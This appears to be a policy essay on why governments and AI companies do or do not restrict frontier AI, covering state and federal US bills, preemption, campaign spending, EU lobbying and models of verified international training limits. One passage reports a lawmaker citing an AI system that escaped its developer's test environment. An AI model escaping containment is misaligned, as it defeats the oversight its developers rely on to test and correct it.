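The 14-day wait is the purest case of restraint for others' benefit, and the one Anthropic cut furthest. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as his own company's wait. Safety researchers can use the new model during the wait, and older models can continue to help with all other work.

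BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race, which is consistent with both theories. Investors who worry only about rivals should accept a 90-day wait once every frontier developer faces the same one, while investors who want revenue sooner should resist it even then. Amodei's request for a common rule fits a worry about rivals, but Anthropic's lobbying will be better evidence if Congress takes up the proposal.

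Amodei calls the six-week training delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead, and it uses up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over China. A company that cared only about winning would not give up that much of its lead.

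The delay looks small compared with the speed-up. A company that lost six weeks of work every year but worked at METR's doubled pace for the other 46 would make as much progress as it once made in 92 weeks. At 1.4 times the old pace, it would make 64 weeks' worth. The lost time would cancel the speed-up only at 1.1 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, where the company would make about 51 weeks of progress in a 52-week year. This calculation overstates the effect of the delay, because researchers keep working while the training run waits.

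Shareholders did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If shareholders had expected the steps to cost them a lot, the price should have fallen. But the stock is volatile, had dipped below its offer price the week before, and may have risen because of other news. One day's price is weak evidence that the steps cost shareholders little, but it counts slightly against the view that investors are what prevents companies from holding back.

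All this fits the standard free-riding model, in which a leader does something, but less than it thinks everyone should do. It also fits a company that picks the kinds of restraint its owners will tolerate. Karpf would add that Anthropic was winning when it proposed the slowdown, so a freeze in the rankings would suit it. But the behavior is also consistent with the shared-danger view, since a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can rationally wait at the safety threshold while its rival catches up. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the training run anyway. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay, and Mowshowitz thinks that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes acts because it is forced to.

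Better evidence will come in January 2027, because Amodei has promised to extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough. If a company kept waiting for many months while its rivals overtook it, its decision would be hard to explain by free-riding or by its owners' interests.

### Whether other governments followed the United States

The United States has taken a step in AI policy similar to its exit from the Kyoto Protocol. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. At a summit in Paris the next month, Vice President JD Vance warned Europeans against excessive regulation, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Most leading developers are American, so no other country's withdrawal could matter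 more. Under the strong free-rider view, we would expect other governments to have dropped their own rules in response.

The European Union kept its rules for the most powerful models and softened others. Its AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and the obligations for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, seven months after Trump's order. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. But the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for AI, and in November it proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

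The choice of which obligations to delay seems to reflect domestic politics more than fear of free riders. The obligations that began on time fall mostly on American companies, while the postponed ones fall on thousands of European firms that build or use AI. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year delay. The Commission said the reason was that the technical standards firms needed were not ready. American pressure may also have mattered, since Trump was threatening tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. But if that pressure had been decisive, the Commission should have first relaxed the rules that bind American developers.

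China added rules in the same period. Online services have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law with a passage on AI safety took effect in January 2026. Much of this serves censorship and public order, which benefit the Chinese government whatever Washington does, so the rules are weak evidence about whether it would limit severe risks without similar US limits. China dropped a general AI law from its 2025 legislative plan after including it in the plans for 2023 and 2024.

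South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump took office, and had a year to repeal or delay it. The law took effect on schedule in January 2026, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. A government could keep a rule that burdens developers so little whether the obstacle to coordination is free-riding or conflict between winners and losers.

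Britain is the best evidence for the strong view. The Labour Party won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the new government put off the bill. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers wanted to align themselves with the Trump administration. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. It renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which continued to test models.

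Even so, Britain's fear of losing access to its best AI models, which it imports, may explain the bill's delay better than either free-riding or conflict between winners and losers. Britain does not seem to have concluded that its own caution was pointless without America's. Its ministers reportedly cared about relations with Washington, and seeking a stronger state's favour is not free-riding on it. Conflict inside Britain does not explain the delay well either, because the bill would have burdened mostly American companies.

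Four cases are few, and they do not rule out weaker versions of the free-rider explanation. Nobody can observe how strict Europe would have been if Biden's order had stayed in force. None of the four governments limited how fast companies may develop AI. Such a limit is the rule most exposed to free-riding, but it would also cost the industry most, so its absence does not show which explanation is right.

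### What voters say

When Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer such rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want this answer.

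The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, commissioned a poll question that bears more directly on the race between countries. In mid-2024 the pollster YouGov asked about 1,000 Americans whether they preferred a careful, controlled approach or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of Democrats and three quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose.

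These answers resemble the climate surveys, in which most Americans wanted their country to act whatever others did. But they are weaker evidence because respondents were not told that China had refused the same rule. Someone could accept slower progress while assuming that the United States would stay ahead. Respondents were also not told how large the cost would be.

Tingley and Tomz's paired questions would fix this. A pollster could ask people whether the United States should require safety tests that delay each new model by three months if China requires them too, and then ask the same people whether it should do so if China does not. Suppose 80% said yes if China required the tests and 65% said yes if it did not. At least 15% of the public would then be conditional cooperators. The true share would be higher if some people wanted tests only if China did not require them.

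Even good answers would not explain why governments do what they do, any more than the climate surveys did.

### Who would accept a rule that China accepted

If China did accept a rule, the people who now argue that it will not stop would probably split.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Taken literally, his objection would disappear if China agreed to a pause that American inspectors could check, since the United States leads and a joint pause would keep it ahead. Xi did not offer this in his November appeal, so Trump's refusal does not show whether the United States would accept it.

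The administration took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline would burden the industry very little, so officials could support one whether they sincerely feared Chinese cheating or wanted to protect American companies.

Amodei rejects a halt to AI development because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. A verified Chinese halt would remove only the first reason, so he would probably still oppose a long one. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's earlier statement that it expected to pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did, unless he objects only to a pause that is long or one-sided. But he supports a slower pace even if China does not slow down. According to Mowshowitz, he answers the China objection by saying that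 America has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

Altman's position is harder to classify. In July he described the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). Someone who wants democracies to win has a reason to keep racing even if China accepts the same limits. Yet the same week he said pacing was "in everyone's interest", and in September he promised evaluators without asking China for anything.

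Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An audit would barely slow a company as rich as OpenAI, and a Chinese audit law would not make a Massachusetts one any cheaper to obey. If Bores is right, fear of Chinese competition does not explain OpenAI's opposition. The company might still have an innocent reason, such as preferring one national rule to a different one in each state.

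Huang's interests run counter to Bessent's argument. If the United States alone capped the computing power that developers may use, Nvidia would sell fewer chips at home but could still hope to win back Chinese customers. A joint cap with China would shrink both markets. If Nvidia's sales explain its politics, the company should therefore like a cap less when China agrees to it. Nvidia's support for a joint cap would be strong evidence against the distributive view.

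## What decides AI safety law inside a country?

Lawmakers can pass an AI safety law without any promise from other countries. In the strong free-rider view, they will wait for one, and in the standard version, they will pass only laws with low economic costs until other countries act. In the distributive view, foreign rules matter little, and a law passes when the groups that want it are stronger than the groups that would lose from it. The law weakens if the balance shifts toward its opponents.

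California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on frontier AI, and Congress has passed none. If free-riding were the main obstacle, the states should be less likely than Congress to pass such laws, because a small jurisdiction keeps little of the benefit of its own caution. California has about 0.5% of the world's people and the United States about 4%. If an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, the United States would therefore get more than eight times as large a share of a safety law's benefit as California would.

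A defender of the free-rider view could reply that the state laws cost little. The companies' presence in California also gives the state's officials unusual power over them. But the simplest explanation is that Democrats control all three state governments, while Congress has been closely divided.

### Two bills in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to publish a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

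OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed the bill. Its supporters included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. In August 2024, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue over careless practices that had not yet caused harm. Anthropic had asked for much of this, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

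Opponents did talk about competition. OpenAI warned Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and argued that Congress should handle matters of American competitiveness and national security. Legislators voted for the bill anyway. Newsom's main objection was that the bill chose models by size and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He did not argue that the state should wait for others, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". He also noted in his message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which fits the distributive view but does not prove that the companies' wishes decided the matter.

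Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had criticized SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener based his second bill, SB 53, on that approach. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, protect employees who raise safety concerns and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

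SB 53 left out the duties that could have delayed a release or led to a large court judgment. Shortly before the final votes, Wiener dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while business associations still opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, eight months after Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI. On the strong free-rider view, the weaker federal rules should have made California less willing to act. But the state passed the law once its burden was small enough for most of the industry to tolerate, which fits both the distributive view and the standard free-rider model.

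### How New York came to copy California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it forbade companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, defended it with a free-rider argument. According to *We're all behind The Curve*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, he argued that the act would stop a race to the bottom in which companies have reasons to release dangerous models. Transformer also covered the industry's campaign to defeat the bill.

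Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after the legislature accepted her changes. In a headline that month, Transformer wrote that she "guts the RAISE Act" and was trying to turn it into another SB 53. Her changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest fine by 90%. The bill still included a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, along with a new state office to oversee developers.

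The table compares the main duties in these laws and in the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the US House.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE as passed | RAISE as signed | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes | No | Yes | No | If the Commerce Department orders it |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Yes |
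| Largest ordinary fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation per day |

A $1 million fine equaled about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in August 2026. The main burden of SB 53 on such a company is therefore the work of complying and the embarrassment of a public lapse.

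Hochul said she was building on California's framework to create a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. California's example made it easier for New York to pass a law, but it also gave the industry and the governor a reason to cut the state's bill down to California's level. Neither governor cited the absence of Chinese or European rules as the reason for weakening a bill.

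### The fight over preemption

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rule to replace them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had.

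Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, led the Senate effort to pass the ban. He negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. She soon abandoned the deal because she thought it still left children, artists and conservatives exposed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban. The Senate was less united than that count suggests, since even Cruz voted to delete the ban once he had lost.

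Supporters of preemption argued that fifty sets of rules would help China win the AI race. Greene and Blackburn, both Republicans, turned against the ban on state AI laws over states' rights and the interests of particular domestic groups. China's conduct had not changed and does not seem to have influenced either of them.

The 2025 ban is also evidence of what its backers wanted. A company that holds back on safety only because it fears its rivals should want one strict rule that binds them all. The ban would have freed every company from state rules without replacing them with a common one. Some of its supporters may have hoped that Congress would write a federal rule later, but they were ready to go without one. Cruz's next bill, the SANDBOX Act, would have let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. Hashim's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* reports that the Chamber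 of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council endorsed the bill, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project disliked it.

Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed executive order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, wrote in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that with the order, Sacks had made a promise that his allies now had to fulfil in Congress.

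State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. The White House's March 2026 framework focused on preempting state rules.

### What Congress offered in exchange

In June 2026, supporters of preemption began offering something in exchange for it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the largest developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates objected. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll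 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats objected to the bill because they did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections, and that Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. Neither free-riding nor the interests of AI companies explains the Democrats' motive. A party can reject a bill it partly supports because it expects to write a better one after an election.

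Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents.
- Large developers, which have revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, must also publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit.
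- Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also hire a government-licensed verifier that can see unredacted records at any time.

Under the bill, a verifier that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Department. The department could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a final one. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day. In return for developers, these orders would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After the three-week shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, developers probably placed a high value on a defined procedure with a right of appeal.

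The bill also gives developers limited preemption of state law. States could not add transparency, audit or incident-reporting obligations for AI developers on catastrophic risk, but they would keep laws on minors, state purchases and companies that use AI. According to the summary, the clause targets the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might accept a stricter federal law if it preempts state laws. Suppose three states have different laws that each cost the developer $20 million a year, and the federal law would cost $50 million. The developer pays $60 million now, so it would save $10 million if the federal law replaced the state laws. If the state laws stayed in force, it would pay $110 million. Now suppose the second and third states mostly copy the first, so that each adds only $2 million. The state laws then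 cost $24 million in total, and replacing them with the federal law would cost the developer an extra $26 million. New York's move towards California's text made compliance easier, but it probably also reduced the industry's reason to accept a stricter federal law.

In 2025, supporters of preemption wanted it for ten years and offered nothing in return. Fourteen months later, in July 2026, Obernolte was offering audits, verifiers and emergency powers in exchange for a much narrower override. Chinese rules do not explain the change. That summer's incidents may explain part of it, since Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's test environment as a reason for the bill.

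Houchin was one of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, three from each party. In the press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Houchin and Obernolte both said that America must lead, and Houchin called guardrails necessary for staying ahead of adversaries. None of the six said that American rules should wait for China's.

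Another sponsor, Scott Peters of San Diego, joined seven other California Democrats in Congress in 2024 in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, partly because they thought the issue belonged in Washington. When a federal bill appeared, Peters backed it, so his objection passes the climate researchers' test of sincerity. OpenAI made the same argument in 2024, and its lobbying on a strict federal bill will help show whether it was sincere.

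The Senate bill with a duty of care, still a draft in September, was tougher and included a power to block unsafe models. Stan reports that it too would override state laws. By September there was hardly any time left before the elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again in January 2027.

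### Campaign money in November 2026

Much of the money in AI politics goes through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6. Of this, groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want safety rules or oppose the industry's political power spent $44.4 million.

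| Network | Main sources of money | What it wants | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One federal law that overrides the states | Lost its three competitive races, won safe seats and one in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |
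| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI money politically toxic | All their targets lost |

On the distributive view, the industry should outspend everyone else because the public has trouble organizing. The industry's opponents spent more, but part of the industry was funding them. Anthropic gave $40 million, equal to between five and six hours of its revenue, to the nonprofit behind Public First. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans together gave $75 million to Leading the Future. The contest was largely between AI companies and investors with different interests, and the losing network still has more than $20 million to spend.

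Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the Democratic wave. In the results she lists for Public First, all four Democrats it backed won, but only one of its five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Predicting that the Democrats would win and the Republicans would lose would have been right for eight of the nine candidates, compared with five for predicting that everyone Public First backed would win.

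The other groups' records have the same weakness. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claim eleven defeats between them, but both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their claims cover ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. The usual sides were reversed in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, which is consistent with party mattering more than AI money, though one race is weak evidence.

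### What the elections say about voters

*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for Democrats, with a few still undecided. It called AI a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. It found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Catastrophic risk is not among these issues, so votes based on them are weak evidence of support for testing or pacing.

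An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The result does not separate AI from data centres or show which way they influenced voters, who can also name several major factors at once. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits Democrats' victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI touched on issues that did move voters, such as the economy and corruption. These accounts are compatible, and none includes an estimate of how many votes AI changed.

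The local measures give much clearer evidence, because voters were asked about one thing. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 votes. A town that blocks a data centre gets the benefit of quiet streets itself, so it has no free-rider problem. The companies that lose are also mostly based elsewhere. Both theories predict that such measures pass easily, but neither prediction applies to a national law that protects the whole world from a danger most voters have never seen.

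These votes could still slow AI. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Safety campaigners who want to slow AI might get more help from local opposition to data centres than from Congress, though no one would be deliberately using the extra time for safety work.

Trahan (2026) does read the results as a mandate, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim reasons that lawmakers will fear the industry's campaign money less after its losses, so he expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. If that happens while Chinese policy stays the same, it will support the distributive view.

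Trump could still veto it, and by WilmerHale's count an override would take 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans. Hashim thinks the defeat might make Trump more willing to sign, but two weeks later Trump was in Shenzhen opposing global regulation.

### Where the allies agree and where they collide

Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, describes a backlash that has put Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, Trump's former strategist, on the same side. The groups in this loose alliance mostly share a wish to make AI companies accountable to someone. The table lists what each group wants, partly inferred from its other positions.

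| Group | Main demand | View of preemption | Likely quarrel with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Protection against layoffs and automation | Against | Construction workers want the data centres that others want to stop |
| Parents' groups | Limits on chatbots for children | Against, unless child-safety laws survive | Could accept a deal that ignores catastrophic risk |
| Opponents of data centres | Local bans and lower electricity bills | Against any override of local control | Little interest in testing models |
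| Safety organisations | Testing, audits, pacing | Split over a narrow version | Some would trade away state powers that others need |
| Anthropic | Testing, evaluators, a speed limit | A federal floor that states may exceed | It builds the technology that the others distrust |
| Conservatives worried about China | Chip export controls | Split | Many oppose slowing American developers |

Preemption divides these groups most because a deal on it can achieve one group's goal by giving up another's. A safety organisation might accept a ban on new state laws in return for federal audits, while a union that hopes for a state law on layoffs would only lose. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues that such bargains are unstable because Democrats would ask for more exceptions, and each exception would lose Republican votes. It adds that safety groups that abandoned their allies now would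 lack help in later fights. Leicht, by contrast, valued the June draft because it would begin to build federal machinery, and argued that waiting for a better bill loses time.

The election weakened part of the argument for compromise. Before it, a Republican majority needed seven Democrats to reach the 60 Senate votes that end a debate. With 55 seats, Democrats need five Republicans, so they can drop more of what Republicans wanted from preemption. Amodei now wants any federal bill to be mainly a floor that states could exceed, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage and supports it. Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest preemption for frontier safety, but sees more room for it on content labels, deepfakes and child safety. A parents' group would need close to the reverse.

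The populist groups also want to make AI-industry money toxic, while the safety network is largely funded by it. Public First wants both parties to take up the issue, whereas the populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Unions complicate the fight over data centres because they defend the projects, as Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* notes. The article suggests inflation as a target that more voters would recognize. Opposition to higher prices might well hold a wider coalition together, but a law to curb them would not necessarily make any AI model safer.

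Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to split, because many different kinds of Democrat won. A broad but divided majority would most likely produce a bill with something for everyone, and its frontier safety provisions would be easy to cut, since few voters asked for them.

### The lobbying behind Europe's delay

The European Union had the same fight with different losers. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against those duties, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral. The final Act kept binding duties but applied the heaviest only to the most powerful models, which few European companies could build.

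The heads of Airbus, ASML, Mistral and other companies tried again in July 2025 with the letter asking for a two-year delay to the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission first answered that there would be no pause. In November it proposed postponing only the high-risk rules, over the objections of more than 120 civil society groups and unions.

The free-rider view would have predicted the opposite choice. The high-risk rules, such as those against unfair credit scoring or hiring software, protect people in Europe, so foreigners cannot free-ride on them. Rules that make powerful models safer protect the whole world, but Europe bears some of the burden because it gets access to the models later. The Commission kept the rules for powerful models and delayed the high-risk rules. The distributive view explains this more easily, since European firms bore most of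 the cost of the high-risk rules.

The companies did cite foreign competition, and their argument has some merit. A European manufacturer that pays to certify its AI systems may find it harder to export to countries without such rules. But inside Europe, its American and Chinese competitors must obey the same Act. The missing technical standards probably helped the companies too, since lobbyists can much more easily delay a rule that is not ready.

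### What each view would have lawmakers do

If free-riding is the main obstacle, lawmakers should sort rules by which countries benefit from them. Incident reports and protection against hackers are probably worthwhile for a country even if it adopts them alone. Making developers wait a long time before they use a new model to help build its successor is a bigger sacrifice, so a legislature could make the long wait depend on other countries' rules. For example, Congress could require 14 days now and 90 once the government certifies that China has an equivalent rule. But whoever makes the certification can block the longer wait forever by withholding it. The climate experiments on conditional pledges are also evidence against making much of a law conditional.

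In the distributive view, waiting for reciprocity wastes the months when supporters are strong. In the same essay, Leicht advised campaigners to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to pass something before the presidential primaries ended the opportunity. Legislators can also compensate a law's opponents. Narrow preemption compensates developers, and wage insurance or lower electricity bills would compensate people whom AI harms and who might otherwise use their votes on other bills. Money for workers does not reduce the opposition of a company that faces an audit, though it may keep the workers in the coalition.

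The FRONTIER Act would also create a new interest group by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would have a reason to defend the law once it was in force. Their independence would be in doubt because the developers would pay them, and under the bill the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report on that independence every year. The verifiers would be a small group and would still need allies among insurers and security firms.

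If the main obstacle is that officials underestimate a shared danger, the least demanding useful law is one that gives them the facts. Houchin's remarks suggest that an official who learns of a near-disaster through a mandatory report may change position without any payment or foreign promise. But this depends on companies recognizing incidents and reporting them honestly. It would also have less effect on a president who concludes from the same report that America must develop the technology first.

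## Which international agreements does each view predict?

Different kinds of AI agreement remove different obstacles. Inspections help when both sides would hold back but each fears that the other will cheat. Trade penalties help when a country would rather stay out no matter what the others do. Neither helps much when a domestic industry can stop its own government from joining.

### Verified limits on training

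The AI Futures Project suggests one way to limit training: companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with access to the companies' systems would check the split. Checking is harder between rival countries, because inspectors may copy what they see.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explores attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to certify what the chip had done. A government could then prove it had kept to a limit without fully opening its data centres. This might soften China's objection to letting outsiders see its companies' models. Nobody has yet built a version that two hostile governments would trust.

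Aarne and Petrie then work out when two rival powers would keep such an agreement. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 1. Winning an uncontrolled race is worth more than that, while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. A side that cheats first can expect

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning.

Cheating is worthwhile if the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the chance of winning, is above 1. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe in an uncontrolled race at 10%. Since 1.5 × 0.9 is 1.35, a cheater needs a chance of winning above 74%.

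The cheater's chance of winning depends on how soon the other side notices. If the other side notices at once, both start the race together and the cheater has about a 50% chance. If it notices a year later, the cheater has a year's lead. The table assumes, for illustration, that each month of undetected cheating adds 4 percentage points to the cheater's chance.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Cheating pays if the chance of winning is above | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
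|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 30% | 95% | 11 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 6 weeks |
| 2 | 30% | 71% | 5 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | Nothing is fast enough |

In the bottom row a government would break the agreement openly, since it would prefer even a race from a level start to restraint. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of 1.5, which is a judgement. Aarne and Petrie note that a government valuing resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. The 10% is also uncertain, though they have some basis for it. The median answer in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and an uncoordinated race should be more dangerous than the average future.

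If the danger is high enough, cheating leaves even a side that is certain to win worse off than complying would. With a victory worth 1.5, the threshold is a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. (Aarne and Petrie give a cutoff that works out at two in three, but their formula implies one in three.) The free-rider view and the shared-danger view can thus share a formula and differ only in the numbers. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, slower inspections are enough when the danger is greater.

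Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that counting defeat as no better than catastrophe makes the agreement look more stable than it is, because most governments would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy everyone. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, a government in the first row needs only a 68% chance of winning to gain from cheating, and inspectors have a little over four months to catch it.

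The chips could also enforce the limit themselves by blocking forbidden jobs, under rules that no member could change without the others' digital signatures. Aarne and Petrie, though, expect an agreement based on reporting alone to be more stable in most cases. A government that catches another cheating under a reporting agreement can drop its own limits the same day. If the limits are built into the chips, a member that gets around them can race ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. But under a reporting agreement every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips, so a collapse could start a very fast race.

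The country leading the race may not want to join an equal agreement. With the first row's numbers, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and only 1 from the agreement. The laggard expects 0.27 from racing, so it could offer the leader concessions worth more than 0.08 and still do better than by racing. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% instead of 10%, the leader expects 0.96 from racing and would join without concessions.

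### How a climate club works

Treaty inspections don't affect countries that never sign. William Nordhaus's climate club would put tariffs on such countries' goods until they joined. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows when such tariffs work and when they backfire.

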